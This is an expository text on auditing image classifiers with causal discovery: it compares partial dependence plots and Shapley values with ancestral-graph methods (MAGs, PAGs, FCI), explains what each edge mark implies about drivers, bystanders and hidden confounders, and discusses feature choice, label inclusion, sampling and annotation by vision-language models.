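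The two interventions sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether a feature drives the prediction at all. Suppose a simpler classifier outputs 1 whenever there is a horizontal bar. Editing a vertical bar into the image would then have no effect. Changing the scene would still have a large effect, with 72% of outputs positive if every scene had a vertical bar and 14% if none did.

"Drives the prediction" therefore has two meanings, and which one matters depends on the question. If a hospital wants to know whether its pneumonia network responds to the metal token, it needs the effect of editing the image. If it wants to know whether a drug that clears fluid from the lungs will change how many films the network flags, it needs the effect of changing the scene, since the drug may alter other findings as well. An arrow in the graphs that Sani and colleagues learn means that a feature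 is a direct or indirect cause, so it describes the effect of changing the scene. For the simpler classifier, a correct graph without the horizontal bar would have an arrow from the vertical bar to the prediction, even though the classifier doesn't respond to vertical bars.

### Partial dependence plots

Several popular methods score a feature's importance by averaging over the other features, and some of them can be interpreted causally. The simplest is the *partial dependence plot*, a curve showing how the average outcome computed by a model g changes with one of its input variables. Each point on the curve is the average outcome when that variable is set to a chosen value in every record and the other variables are left unchanged.

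Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for this curve is the same as Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, a standard way to estimate a causal effect from records:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average of E[Y | X = x, W] over the population's distribution of W.

Here W stands for the other variables. A *back-door path* is a route between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow into X, such as a route through a common cause. The formula gives the effect of X only if W blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X causes. A partial dependence plot uses every other variable in the model as W, whether or not W then meets these conditions.

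Zhao and Hastie were mainly interested in outcomes in the world, such as house prices, rather than a model's output. In data on 506 areas around Boston, prices barely changed as air pollution rose until it reached a high level, and then they dropped. To interpret this as an effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other variables, such as crime or distance from the centre, and that those variables block every back-door path. Even then, they left open whether the drop was causal or came from a remaining confounder.

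The shapes example shows what happens when the conditions fail. Suppose an auditor fits a flexible model to records of the shapes and outputs, to predict the output from the shapes. If all four shapes are on record, the curve for the triangle is correctly flat, and the curve for the vertical bar rises from 0% to 42%. This rise is the effect of editing the vertical bar, but not the effect of changing the scene, because the curve averages over horizontal bars, which the vertical bar influences.

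Without the horizontal bar, both curves are wrong. The curve for the triangle rises from 29% to 42%, although the triangle has no effect. The curve for the vertical bar rises from 0% to 75%, which matches neither the 72% from changing the scene nor the 42% from editing. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because these figures already assume a perfect fit to the recorded shapes.

### Shapley values

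*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players of a cooperative game. When they are used to explain a prediction, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the prediction for one input and the average prediction. The calculation starts from the average prediction and fixes the features one at a time at their values in this input, while the rest still vary as they do in the population. Each feature's share is the change in the average prediction when it is fixed, averaged over all possible orders.

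Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum proposed a causal version in 2020, which Sani and colleagues describe as relying on back-door adjustment. When one fixes a feature in this version, the others keep their ordinary distribution and don't shift to values that typically accompany it. Sani and colleagues argue that even this version can mislead when a driver is missing. In their example, the label Y causes three features, Z₂ and Z₃ also cause Z₁, and the prediction is

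Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂.

For an input in which Z₁ equals its average, the true Shapley value of Z₁ is −½ · μ₀ · Cov(Z₁, Z₃), where the covariance Cov(Z₁, Z₃) measures how far the two features vary together. The factor of one half arises because Z₁ is fixed before Z₃ in only half of the orders. In those orders, fixing Z₁ breaks the link between the two features and changes the average of their product by minus the covariance. In the other half, Z₃ is already fixed, and replacing a varying Z₁ with its average changes nothing.

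Sani and colleagues calculate that if Z₃ is missing, the value attributed to Z₁ becomes (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁), where lowercase letters stand for the values in this input. This is zero when Z₁ is at its average, so a feature that matters appears to contribute nothing.

However, the formula still contains z₃, and an auditor who never recorded Z₃ has no value to put there. The calculation in the appendix treats the missing feature as a known constant. That would suit someone who edited Z₁ and Z₂ in a single image and left Z₃ as it was, but such a person is experimenting on the classifier, so the result isn't confounded. An auditor who has only records would have to fit a model of the prediction to Z₁ and Z₂. If all the noise follows a normal distribution, the same steps then give

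−½ · μ₀ · [Cov(Z₁, Z₃) + b · Var(Z₁)],

where Var(Z₁) is the variance of Z₁, and b is the weight on Z₁ in a regression of Z₃ on Z₁ and Z₂. In the special case where Z₂ is unrelated to the other two features, this is exactly twice the true value. The general warning holds, since a missing driver does distort the scores, but the distorted value isn't zero.

A zero would have been weak evidence in any case. If μ₀ were 0, the true value for Z₁ would be μ₁(z₁ − E[Z₁]), which is also zero when z₁ equals its average, even though every feature is recorded and Z₁ is clearly a cause of the prediction.

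The shapes example shows this more clearly. Suppose again that the auditor hasn't recorded horizontal bars. The fitted model then gives images with a vertical bar and a triangle but no circle a 95% chance of a positive output, 59 percentage points above the average. The Shapley calculation assigns 45 of these points to the vertical bar, 12 to the triangle and 1 to the absence of a circle; the remaining point is due to rounding. If the auditor had recorded horizontal bars, the triangle's share would be zero.

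### What the causal variants assume

Other methods use more causal information, but the auditor must supply it. In 2020, Heskes and colleagues developed "causal Shapley values", which use known causal relations among the features. In 2023, Loftus and colleagues proposed causal dependence plots, a causal counterpart to partial dependence plots. According to Sani and colleagues, both approaches assume that nothing unmeasured confounds the chosen features and the prediction. That assumption is safe when the features are the classifier's complete inputs, but poor when they are findings on an X-ray.

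In *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*, Gao and Zhao (2025) argue that most existing explanation tools are associational rather than causal, and support this with two paradoxical examples. Their alternative measures the importance of a set of inputs, or of an interaction between inputs, by what the output would have been had the inputs been different. It also works for inputs that depend on one another, but then it requires an acyclic causal graph of how the inputs are related.

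Jung and colleagues' 2022 method comes closest to what an auditor of named features needs, because it calculates Shapley values for graphs that include hidden confounders. However, it requires the correct graph, which the auditor doesn't have. Sani and colleagues consider the method promising and propose learning the graph first. Their own method used only records of the circle, triangle, vertical bar and output, and found that a hidden common cause links the triangle to the output.

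## What directed, double-headed and uncertain edges say

A graph of the circle, triangle, vertical bar and output leaves out the horizontal bar, and ordinary arrows between the remaining points can't show that something unrecorded connects the triangle to the output. *Ancestral Graph Markov Models* (Richardson and Spirtes, 2002) illustrates the problem with a patient who receives two randomised treatments, one after the other. Each treatment affects only its own outcome, while the patient's underlying health affects both outcomes. If nobody records the patient's health, no graph made only of arrows between the other four variables implies exactly the independences in the data. With enough data, an analyst who considers only such graphs will add an arrow from the first treatment to the second outcome, although there is no such effect.

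The analyst could draw the hidden variables, but there is no limit to how many could be added, so there would be infinitely many graphs to compare. Richardson and Spirtes leave the hidden variables out and represent their influence with a second type of edge, the double-headed edge (↔).

### Maximal ancestral graphs

A *maximal ancestral graph* (MAG) contains only the recorded variables, with at most one edge between any two of them. It is *ancestral* because the ends of each edge show whether one variable is a direct or indirect cause of the other. An arrowhead at a variable means that it is not a cause of the variable at the other end, while a plain end, called a *tail*, means that it is. The graph is *maximal* because any two variables with no edge between them are independent given some (possibly empty) set of the other recorded variables.

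*Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs* (Zhang, 2008) describes how to derive the MAG from a known causal graph that includes the hidden variables. An edge joins two recorded variables if they remain dependent conditional on every set of the other recorded variables. The edge is an arrow from A to B if A is a cause of B, and double-headed if neither causes the other.

In the graph of the shapes, the circle has no edge to the vertical bar or the output because it is independent of both. The circle makes triangles more likely, so an arrow runs from the circle to the triangle. An arrow also runs from the vertical bar to the triangle, because the vertical bar makes horizontal bars more likely and they make triangles more likely. Another arrow runs from the vertical bar to the output. The triangle and the output stay associated no matter which other recorded shapes are held fixed, but neither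 causes the other, so the edge between them is double-headed.

An auditor doesn't know the full causal graph, only the independences in the records. Several MAGs can imply the same independences, and such MAGs are called *Markov equivalent*. For example, replacing the arrow from the vertical bar to the output with a double-headed edge would not change the independences the graph implies.

A *partial ancestral graph* (PAG) summarises all the MAGs that are equivalent in this way. These MAGs all join the same pairs of variables, so the PAG does too. In Zhang's definition, each end of an edge in the PAG has an arrowhead if it has one in every equivalent MAG, a tail if it has one in every equivalent MAG, and a circle mark (o) otherwise. These marks are unrelated to the circles in the images.

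| Pair | MAG | PAG, given that the output causes no shape |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and triangle | circle → triangle | circle o→ triangle |
| Vertical bar and triangle | vertical bar → triangle | vertical bar o→ triangle |
| Vertical bar and output | vertical bar → output | vertical bar o→ output |
| Triangle and output | triangle ↔ output | triangle ↔ output |
| Circle and vertical bar | no edge | no edge |
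| Circle and output | no edge | no edge |

### Why the prediction's end has an arrowhead

The records alone wouldn't support every mark in the last column. They would give triangle ←o output, which means that the output may cause triangles. Sani and colleagues rule this out by assuming, as background knowledge, that a prediction doesn't cause the features of its own input. The assumption holds here because changing the output doesn't change the image.

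An arrowhead at a variable means that it doesn't cause the variable at the other end. The prediction doesn't cause any of the features, so every edge that reaches it has an arrowhead there. Only the mark at the feature's end can vary, which leaves four possible relations between a feature Z and the prediction Ŷ: Z → Ŷ, Z ↔ Ŷ, Z o→ Ŷ or no edge. The triangle is a bystander because its edge to the prediction has an arrowhead at both ends. The arrowhead at the triangle comes from the pattern of independences, and the one at the prediction comes from the auditor's knowledge of how classifiers work.

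That knowledge could be wrong in some audits. If annotators saw the classifier's output while labelling the features, the output could influence what they recorded.

The table below assumes that the graph is correct and that no selection affected the sample.

| Link | What an auditor may conclude | What does not follow | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | The feature is a direct or indirect cause of the prediction | That the classifier responds to the feature itself, that the effect is large, or that there is no confounding as well | Check whether the edge is visible (defined below), then edit the feature in the input |
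| Z ↔ Ŷ | The feature is a bystander, and some driver is missing from the list | What the missing driver is | Look for properties that accompany the feature, record them and learn the graph again |
| Z o→ Ŷ | The association remains whichever recorded features are held fixed, and the feature may be a cause | That the feature is a driver, or that a hidden confounder exists | Add background knowledge or further features, or change the feature and watch the prediction |
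| No edge | The feature has no effect that bypasses the other recorded features | That the feature has no effect through those features | Follow the paths through other features, and check that the sample was large enough |

### The double-headed edge

In a MAG, as Zhang explains, a double-headed edge A ↔ B means that neither variable causes the other, so some hidden variable must cause both. Z ↔ Ŷ therefore means that changing Z doesn't affect the prediction, whether someone changes it in the scene or in the input, as with the triangle.

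An edge between the prediction and a feature that isn't a cause also implies that at least one cause is missing from the list of features. If an auditor had recorded every feature that affects the prediction without going through another recorded feature, the edge wouldn't be there. Any feature that wasn't a cause would be independent of the prediction once those features were held fixed, as in the test by Chen and Bhatia.

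The graph does not identify that driver. In the shapes example it is the horizontal bar, but the same four variables would have the same edges if the hidden cause were line thickness or a stain in the corner. The auditor still learns where to look, because the missing driver is associated with the triangle. The connection may be indirect, since the path from the hidden common cause to either variable can pass through other recorded variables, as Zhang notes in a footnote.

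Sometimes the unrecorded cause is a finer version of a feature the auditor has recorded. Doctors draw pen marks near suspicious moles. Suppose the irregularity of a mole's border leads them to mark it, and a skin-cancer classifier responds to the irregularity but ignores the mark. If the auditor hasn't recorded the border, the correct MAG has the edge pen mark ↔ prediction. Recording the border only as regular or irregular may not remove the edge, because among moles recorded as irregular, those with the most irregular borders would still be more likely to have both a pen mark and a positive prediction. A precise measurement of irregularity would remove it.

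### The circle mark

In the PAG for the shapes, the edge from the vertical bar to the output has a circle at the bar. Some of the equivalent MAGs have a directed edge from the bar to the output and others have a double-headed edge, and all of them fit the records equally well.

Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012), in *Learning High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent and Selection Variables*, give a small example of how this happens. Suppose X₁ and X₃ are independent, both are associated with X₂, and there are no other independences. X₁ and X₃ could both cause X₂. Or one hidden variable could cause X₁ and X₂ and another could cause X₂ and X₃, with neither X₁ nor X₃ affecting X₂. In both cases X₂ does not cause X₁ or X₃, so the PAG is X₁ o→ X₂ ←o X₃, with arrowheads at X₂ and circles at X₁ and X₃.

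A circle mark shows that an edge could end in either a tail or an arrowhead, but not how likely each is. The PAG for the shapes has three circle marks, and any combination of tails and arrowheads is possible, so eight MAGs fit it. Four of them have an arrow from the vertical bar to the output, but this doesn't make the chance that the vertical bar is a driver 50%, because the count gives no reason to consider the eight graphs equally likely. As Colombo and colleagues note, each MAG also represents infinitely many causal graphs with different hidden variables.

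A circle mark depends on which independences hold, not on how strong the associations are. For example, the vertical bar's edge has a circle mark even though the bar has the largest effect of any shape when the scene changes.

Sani and colleagues interpret Z o→ Ŷ to mean that the feature causes the prediction, that unmeasured confounding exists, or both, so the edge doesn't establish confounding. A feature that affects the prediction without any confounding can still have a circle mark if a graph with a hidden confounder would fit equally well.

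If the graph is already correct, more records of the same variables won't remove a circle mark. Sani and colleagues learn PAGs with an algorithm called FCI, and Zhang (2008), in *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery*, added rules that make it *complete*. This means that, under the usual assumptions, it finds every causal conclusion that the pattern of dependences and independences determines. A circle mark therefore remains only where that pattern doesn't determine the answer.

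Recording more features can help but may not. If the auditor adds the horizontal bar, the edge between the triangle and the output disappears. The edges from both bars to the output still have circle marks, because a graph in which hidden variables produce both associations would imply the same independences. An auditor who knew that the list of features was now complete could replace the circle marks with tails, since no hidden variable could then confound the bars and the output. Knowledge about one edge can also determine marks on others. Wang, Qin and Zhou, in *Sound and Complete Causal Identification with Latent Variables Given Local Background Knowledge*, provide rules for working out those marks when the graph may have hidden confounders.

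### What a directed edge leaves open

An arrow from a feature to the prediction means only that the feature causes the prediction, directly or indirectly. The classifier may respond to an unrecorded feature that lies between the two. For example, the earlier classifier responded only to horizontal bars, but if those were not recorded, the graph would still have an arrow from the vertical bar to the prediction.

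An arrow can appear from a feature to the prediction even when the feature affects the prediction only through another recorded feature. Suppose an enlarged heart leads to fluid around the lungs, and a network responds to the fluid and also to patches of infected lung tissue, which can cause fluid too. The auditor records the heart and the fluid, but not the patches. Across all films, the heart is associated with the prediction through the fluid. Among films with fluid, an enlarged heart already accounts for some of the fluid, so films with enlarged hearts show patches less often than the others, and the heart is still associated with the prediction. No set of recorded variables makes the two independent. Because the heart is also a cause of the prediction, the MAG has an arrow from the heart to the prediction.

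An arrow doesn't rule out confounding, as *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) points out. A MAG allows only one edge between two variables, and if one causes the other, that edge has to be an arrow even if they also share a hidden cause. In an example Zhang uses, a person's profession influences both income and smoking. When profession is unrecorded, the MAG has an ordinary arrow between income and smoking and contains no double-headed edge.

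The arrow from the vertical bar to the output is also confounded, because the unrecorded label makes both bars more likely. This confounding explains why the observed rate of positive outputs is 80%, while changing the scene gives a rate of 72%.

In an extreme case, confounding may account for almost all of the association. If an auditor recorded the classifier's predicted probability instead of its yes-or-no output, the MAG would have an arrow from the triangle to the prediction, because the triangle has a small weight in the regression. But most of the association between the triangle and the probability would be due to the unrecorded horizontal bar.

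### Visible edges

For some arrows, the rest of the graph does rule out a hidden confounder. Zhang calls these arrows *visible*; *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) notes that other researchers have called them "pure-causal" edges. An arrow A → B is visible if the graph has a variable C with no edge to B that meets one of two conditions:

- There is an edge between C and A with an arrowhead at A.
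- There is a path from C to A that ends in an arrowhead at A, and every variable in between is a collider on the path and has an arrow to B.

The heart and fluid illustrate the first condition if the network responds to the fluid but not to the patches. Among films with the same amount of fluid, the heart is then independent of the prediction, so the MAG is heart → fluid → prediction, with no edge between the heart and the prediction. The heart is C, which makes the arrow from the fluid to the prediction visible. If a hidden variable caused both the fluid and the prediction, the heart would have an edge to the prediction, as it did when the network responded to the patches. The missing edge is evidence that no such variable exists.

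The records of these three variables wouldn't be enough to establish this, because they also fit a graph in which fluid enlarges the heart and a hidden variable causes both the fluid and the prediction. An auditor who knows that fluid doesn't cause the enlarged heart can add an arrowhead at the fluid end of the edge between them, and can then infer the arrow from the fluid to the prediction. The auditor could also get the arrowhead from the data by recording another cause of fluid that was unrelated to the heart.

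An invisible arrow may or may not be confounded, since Zhang proves only that at least one causal graph with a hidden common cause fits the same MAG. A visible arrow rules out hidden confounders but not recorded ones, which an auditor can adjust for.

### The same symbols in other graphs

Chen and Bhatia use a different type of graph, the *acyclic directed mixed graph* (ADMG). It also has arrows and double-headed edges, but they mean something else. According to *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025), people usually read an arrow in an ADMG as direct causal influence, and a double-headed edge as a correlation that comes from outside the graph. Both can hold for the same pair of variables, so an ADMG can join them with both edges. In the shapes example, the ADMG over the four recorded variables would have both an arrow and a double-headed edge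 between the vertical bar and the output, where the MAG has only the arrow.

In an ADMG, a double-headed edge between two variables doesn't rule out that one causes the other. If the graph contains A → B → C and A ↔ C, then A causes C through B. In a MAG, the edge between A and C would have to be A → C. An auditor who applied the MAG's definition of a double-headed edge to the ADMG would therefore mistake A for a bystander when it is a driver.

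### A missing edge

If a feature has no edge to the prediction, the two are independent given *some* set of the recorded variables, but they may still be associated overall. In the graph heart → fluid → prediction, films with enlarged hearts receive more positive predictions, and the association disappears only among films with the same amount of fluid.

They may also become associated when we condition on a different set of variables. The circle and the output are independent overall, but among images with both a vertical bar and a triangle, the output is positive for 95% of those without a circle and 91% of those with one. The triangle is a common effect of the circle and the horizontal bar, so conditioning on it links the circle to the output. An auditor who tested the circle only after adjusting for all the other recorded shapes would find this association and might mistake it for an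 effect of the circle on the output.

A feature with no edge to the prediction can still cause it indirectly. For example, treating the patient's enlarged heart could reduce the fluid and so change the prediction. The missing edge rules out an effect that bypasses the other recorded features, so redrawing the heart on the X-ray while leaving the fluid unchanged would not change the prediction.

To rule out any effect of a feature on the prediction, the auditor has to check the paths from one to the other. Zhang calls a path in a PAG *possibly directed* if none of its edges has an arrowhead pointing back towards the start. If no such path leads from a feature to the prediction, the feature is not a cause. Both paths from the circle to the output go through the triangle. One then follows the edge triangle ↔ output, and the other goes through the vertical bar. On both paths, the edge that leaves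 the triangle has an arrowhead pointing back at it, so neither path is possibly directed. The circle is therefore not a cause of the output in any of the equivalent graphs.

An edge may be missing only because the sample was too small to reveal an association. Hahn, Zajak and colleagues (2026) stress in *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* that failing to reject independence doesn't confirm it, and that one mistaken finding of independence can lead to errors elsewhere in the graph.

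### When the sample was selected

The marks mean something different if a case's properties may have affected whether it entered the dataset (selection). In the definitions Colombo and colleagues use, a tail at a variable then means that the variable causes selection or the variable at the other end of the edge, and an arrowhead means that it causes neither. An auditor can therefore conclude less from a tail, and more from an arrowhead, than if selection were ruled out.

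Suppose a network flags exactly the films with fluid. In the invented archive, which kept only films with fluid or a nodule, it flags 20% of the films with a nodule and all of the films without one. If the auditor hasn't recorded fluid, no recorded variable can remove this association. Nodules influenced which films entered the archive, so the edge has a tail at the nodule and, as usual, an arrowhead at the prediction. The correct graph therefore has an arrow from the nodule to the prediction, even though the network ignores nodules. Someone who assumed no selection would wrongly call the nodule a driver.

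If the auditor does record fluid, the nodule has no edge to the prediction. An *undirected edge* (—), which has a tail at each end, joins the fluid and the nodule because both influenced selection. Richardson and Spirtes prove that when the underlying causal graph consists of ordinary arrows, undirected edges arise only from selection and double-headed edges only from hidden variables. Sani and colleagues leave undirected edges out of their graphs, and *A Transformational Characterization of Markov Equivalence for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) notes that ancestral graphs without them can't represent hidden selection variables.

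FCI can allow for selection, and Zhang's completeness proof covers this case. However, *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) observes that FCI's results leave considerable ambiguity about how the selection worked. An auditor who knows the rule for including films can often learn more from that rule than from the graph.

Selection can even undermine the arrowhead at the prediction. Suppose a hospital archives mainly the films that its network flagged, and an auditor uses this archive to study the same network. The prediction is then a cause of selection, so an edge should have a tail at the prediction's end. It would still be true that a prediction doesn't cause the features of its input, but that would no longer justify an arrowhead.

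## Choosing the features, the prediction variable and the sample

An algorithm learns a graph from a table with a row for each input, a column for each feature and a column for the prediction. The auditor chooses what goes into this table, and these choices affect which edges can appear in the graph and which edge marks the algorithm can determine from the data.

### Which features to record

The list of features should cover both what the task is about, such as fluid in the lung, and artefacts that the classifier might use instead, such as the hospital, the scanner and the image quality. An artefact missing from the list can still influence the graph, but only as a hidden confounder that the graph can't identify. Sani and colleagues name lighting and the settings of the X-ray machine as features that might have been informative, but they were limited to the annotations that came with their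 datasets.

Recording features that vary for reasons of their own also helps, even if they seem irrelevant to the classifier. In the shapes example, the circle has no effect on the output, but recording it shows that the triangle doesn't cause the output, because the circle is associated with the triangle and independent of the output. If the auditor hadn't recorded circles, the vertical bar, the triangle and the output would all be associated with one another, whichever of them was held fixed. The edge from the triangle to the output would then have a circle mark at the triangle, meaning that the auditor couldn't rule out the triangle as a cause.

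Suppose an auditor suspects that a skin-cancer classifier responds to pen marks. Some doctors mark every mole before photographing it and others mark none, and patients see whichever doctor is free. The doctor then affects the mark but has nothing to do with the mole. There are three possible results:

- If the doctor and the prediction are independent, the mark is a bystander.
- If they are associated, but not among photographs that all have a mark or all lack one, the mark is a driver and no hidden variable confounds its effect.
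- If they are associated even then, the mark's edge keeps its circle mark. The auditor can still conclude that the mark is a driver, provided that the doctor can't affect the prediction in any other way.

### How finely to divide the features

Using many narrow features leaves too little data for each comparison. To test whether two variables are independent given four features with five values each, an algorithm must divide the inputs into 625 groups, so a sample of 2,000 films would have about three per group. Sani and colleagues call this data fragmentation. They reduced it in their bird study by merging related attributes and similar values.

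Merging values can also create a hidden confounder. Suppose the auditor of the shapes classifier recorded only whether an image contained a bar of either kind. Among images with a bar, the output is 1 for 82% of those with a triangle and 59% of those without. The triangle would therefore still have an edge to the output, although both drivers had contributed to the merged feature. The hidden confounder would be the kind of bar, which the auditor no longer recorded. It is safest to merge values that are rare and that the classifier probably treats alike.

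A different problem arises when one feature determines another. Suppose each scanner produces its own grain, and a classifier responds to the grain. The grain never varies among films from one scanner, so it is independent of the prediction given the scanner. The scanner is also independent of the prediction given the grain, because it affects the prediction only through the grain. An algorithm that deletes an edge whenever it finds such an independence will disconnect both the scanner and the grain from the prediction, even though the grain causes it. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses a similar chain to show how determinism violates *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph.

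Sani and colleagues exclude even partial cases, where one value of a feature always implies a particular value of another. For example, "large effusion" implies "effusion" (fluid around the lung). An auditor can combine the two into one feature with the values none, small and large. Features that are nearly copies of each other cause similar trouble. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) warns that they are to be expected among measurements at neighbouring points, such as the brightness of adjacent patches of lung.

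Some algorithms try to detect determined variables automatically, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) notes that the earlier methods it reviews don't allow for hidden confounders. An auditor who needs to allow for them should therefore remove the duplicates by hand. If the auditor keeps the scanner and drops the grain, an arrow from the scanner to the prediction will be correct, but it won't show that the classifier responds to the grain.

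### Whether to include the true label

Sani and colleagues leave the true label out of their graphs, but in their own model, including it can remove the edge between the prediction and a feature that merely accompanies it. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and that each of two findings appears in 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones, independently of the other. The classifier outputs 1 exactly when the first finding is present, and the auditor has recorded only the second. The output is then 1 for 68% of patients with the second finding and 32% of those without it. But with or without the second finding, the output is 1 for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The two findings are connected only through the disease, so adding disease status, the true label, to the data removes the edge between the second finding and the prediction.

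The label will have an edge to the prediction, because the disease affects the output through the first finding, which nobody recorded. If the auditor had recorded that finding, the label would carry no further information about the output. An edge between the label and the prediction is therefore a sign that a driver is missing, as the bystander's double-headed edge was earlier.

The label can't remove the edge if the bystander and the driver are connected in some other way. In the shapes example, horizontal bars make triangles more likely whatever the label is:

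| | Output is 1, with a triangle | Output is 1, without a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 62% | 22% |
| Label 0 | 35% | 8% |
| Label 1 | 83% | 52% |

A yes-or-no label may also be too coarse to remove the whole association. For example, chest drains may be more common when more of the lung has collapsed. Mistakes in the label also leave part of the association in place. If one label in ten were wrong in the example of the two findings, 17 of the original 36 percentage points would remain.

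Including the label can hide real drivers when the classifier is accurate. If the output matches the label on 99% of films, it hardly varies among patients with the same label, so real drivers may appear independent of it. It therefore makes sense to learn the graph both with and without the label. If only one suspect feature loses its edge to the output when the label is included, it was probably connected to the drivers through the label, but if nearly every feature does, the classifier's accuracy is a more likely explanation.

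Adding the label as a column lets the algorithm compare patients both with and without holding the label fixed. Restricting the audit to patients with one diagnosis forces the algorithm to hold the label fixed, which is harmful if the label is a common effect of the findings, for instance because radiologists assigned it based on them.

### The decision or the score

Most classifiers compute a score and turn it into a decision with a threshold. The score and the decision can have different drivers. For example, the triangle affects the predicted probability but not the decision at the usual threshold of 50%. With the weights that Sani and colleagues list, the triangle would also be a driver of the decision at a threshold of 40%, even though it would change the decision for fewer than one image in a hundred. These images have a vertical bar, a circle and a triangle but no horizontal bar. Their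 predicted probability is just over 40%, and would fall below the threshold without the triangle.

To study who gets flagged, the auditor should use the decision at the threshold in force. The score is better when staff use it to rank patients, or when the threshold may change. It also retains more information, since a feature can move scores from 0.90 to 0.97 without changing the decision. But with enough data, a test on scores will also detect effects too small to matter. The usual tests for categories don't apply to a continuous score, so the auditor must use another test or divide the score into bands, which splits the data into even smaller groups.

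The score and the decision should not be in the same graph. The score determines the decision, so every feature would be independent of the decision given the score.

### Inputs the classifier has not seen

A large network can memorise its training examples, including those with wrong labels, so that its predictions on them copy the labels. In the shapes example, a classifier that had memorised its training labels would output 1 for 68% of the training images with a vertical bar and 17% of those without, whatever rule it followed on new images. A graph learned from these training images would describe the labels instead of the classifier's behaviour.

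Memorisation also invalidates the argument that nothing confounds the pixels and the prediction, which treats the classifier as a fixed function of its inputs. Each training image's label helped to set the weights that now produce the prediction for that image, so the label affects the prediction without going through the features.

Using only held-out inputs avoids this but can leave very little data. Sani and colleagues reserved 50 of their 239 X-rays for testing. Seven yes-or-no findings can occur in 128 combinations, so 50 X-rays could not support many tests. Sani and colleagues don't state whether they also used the training X-rays to build their graphs.

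The auditor needs true labels only to include them as a column. Any new inputs will do if someone can annotate the features and obtain the predictions, so films from everyday use of the classifier work even if nobody has confirmed the diagnoses.

### How to draw the sample

The best sample is usually a random or consecutive selection of the inputs that people use the classifier on. Researchers often collect cases and controls separately instead, because cases are rare. For example, Sani and colleagues combined 120 X-rays that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia with 120 whose reports listed "no findings".

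By definition, such controls have none of the findings used as features. Suppose a finding is unrelated to pneumonia and appears on 20% of all films. It will appear on about 24 of the 120 cases and on none of the controls. A classifier that ignores the finding and is right about three-quarters of each group will then flag 75% of the films with the finding and 47% of the films without it. This difference comes entirely from the rule for choosing controls. Among the cases alone, the classifier flags 75% of films with or without the finding, so including the label as a column would remove this particular association. Drawing the controls from all films without pneumonia, whatever else they showed, would prevent it.

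Selecting on the label alone is less harmful. In the model, the label has no causes, so taking equal numbers of sick and healthy patients strengthens or weakens some associations but doesn't connect features that were independent before. This no longer holds if something in the graph affects the label. For example, if hospitals differ in how often their patients have pneumonia, selecting on pneumonia will associate the hospital with every other cause of pneumonia.

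Repeated inputs from the same source are another problem. ChestX-ray8, which Sani and colleagues took their images from, contains 108,948 images of fewer than 33,000 patients. Standard independence tests treat every row as a separate observation, so several images of one patient make the evidence look stronger than it is. Using one image per patient avoids this.

### Who annotates the features

Someone or something has to fill in the feature columns, and the choice is mainly between reliability and cost.

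| Source of the features | In its favour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who look at each input | The name of a feature matches what they looked for | Too expensive for large samples |
| Software that searches written reports | Covers thousands of inputs cheaply | Reports omit visible findings and mention suspected ones |
| A vision-language model given a list of features | Works for anything one can describe in words | The model may respond to a different cue |
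| A model that also proposes the features | May suggest a driver nobody had considered | Proposals may be irrelevant or not visible |
| Methods that compress the input into a few numbers | Need no annotation | The numbers have no clear meaning |

Sani and colleagues took their X-ray findings from radiologists' reports. A report reflects what the radiologist knew about the patient as well as what the film shows, so a suspected diagnosis can influence which findings the radiologist mentions. The findings in a report also have the same author, whose habits can be a hidden common cause of them.

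They also tried several automatic methods and found none suitable. One of these, proposed by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt in 2015, learns to make the smallest alteration to an image that will change the target. It produces an altered photograph of one bird, not a named property that someone could look for in other photographs. Sani and colleagues think human judgement may be indispensable at this stage.

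*Vision-language models*, which connect images with text, have since let researchers ask for a named feature directly. Much of the evidence about their reliability comes from *concept bottleneck models*, classifiers that first estimate named concepts and then compute their output from those estimates. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three designs that learn their concepts from a vision-language model instead of human annotators. On some tasks the vision-language model's annotations differed considerably from those of experts, and the classifiers often reached correct outputs from poor concepts. High accuracy on the task therefore does not show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

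One common fault is *leakage*, in which the value for a concept carries information that isn't part of the concept. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a clear case in a system that detects pain from photographs of sheep's faces. In twelve test images, the system classified six of eleven noses as "extended-V" when annotators had labelled them "shallow-U". The system judged all six of these sheep free of pain, partly because of the mistaken nose shape. It had evidently learned some other cue that accompanies healthy sheep. An auditor who used its output as a column called "nose shape" could learn a correct edge but attribute it to nose shape instead of that cue.

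*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept and found that models still reported some of the hidden concepts. Any auditor can run the same check. Debole and colleagues provide another check, which compares how well the estimated concepts and the human annotations predict the label, starting with the concepts least related to it. If the estimates predict the label better, they contain extra information. An auditor could make the same comparison using the classifier's prediction instead of the label.

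Leakage is probably worse in a concept bottleneck model than in an audit, because training on the label pushes the model to encode extra information in its concepts that helps predict the label. A separate annotating model isn't under this pressure if it never receives the label or the prediction. It may still use shortcuts, and if the classifier uses the same ones, that alone will make the annotations associated with the predictions.

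Reliability also varies from one concept to the next, so checking one feature doesn't show that the others are reliable. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) altered regions of retinal photographs and measured how the estimated concepts changed. A system that outlines structures in the image located the concepts more accurately, while a vision-language model was more stable under some kinds of image artefact and responded more appropriately to changes in the blood vessels.

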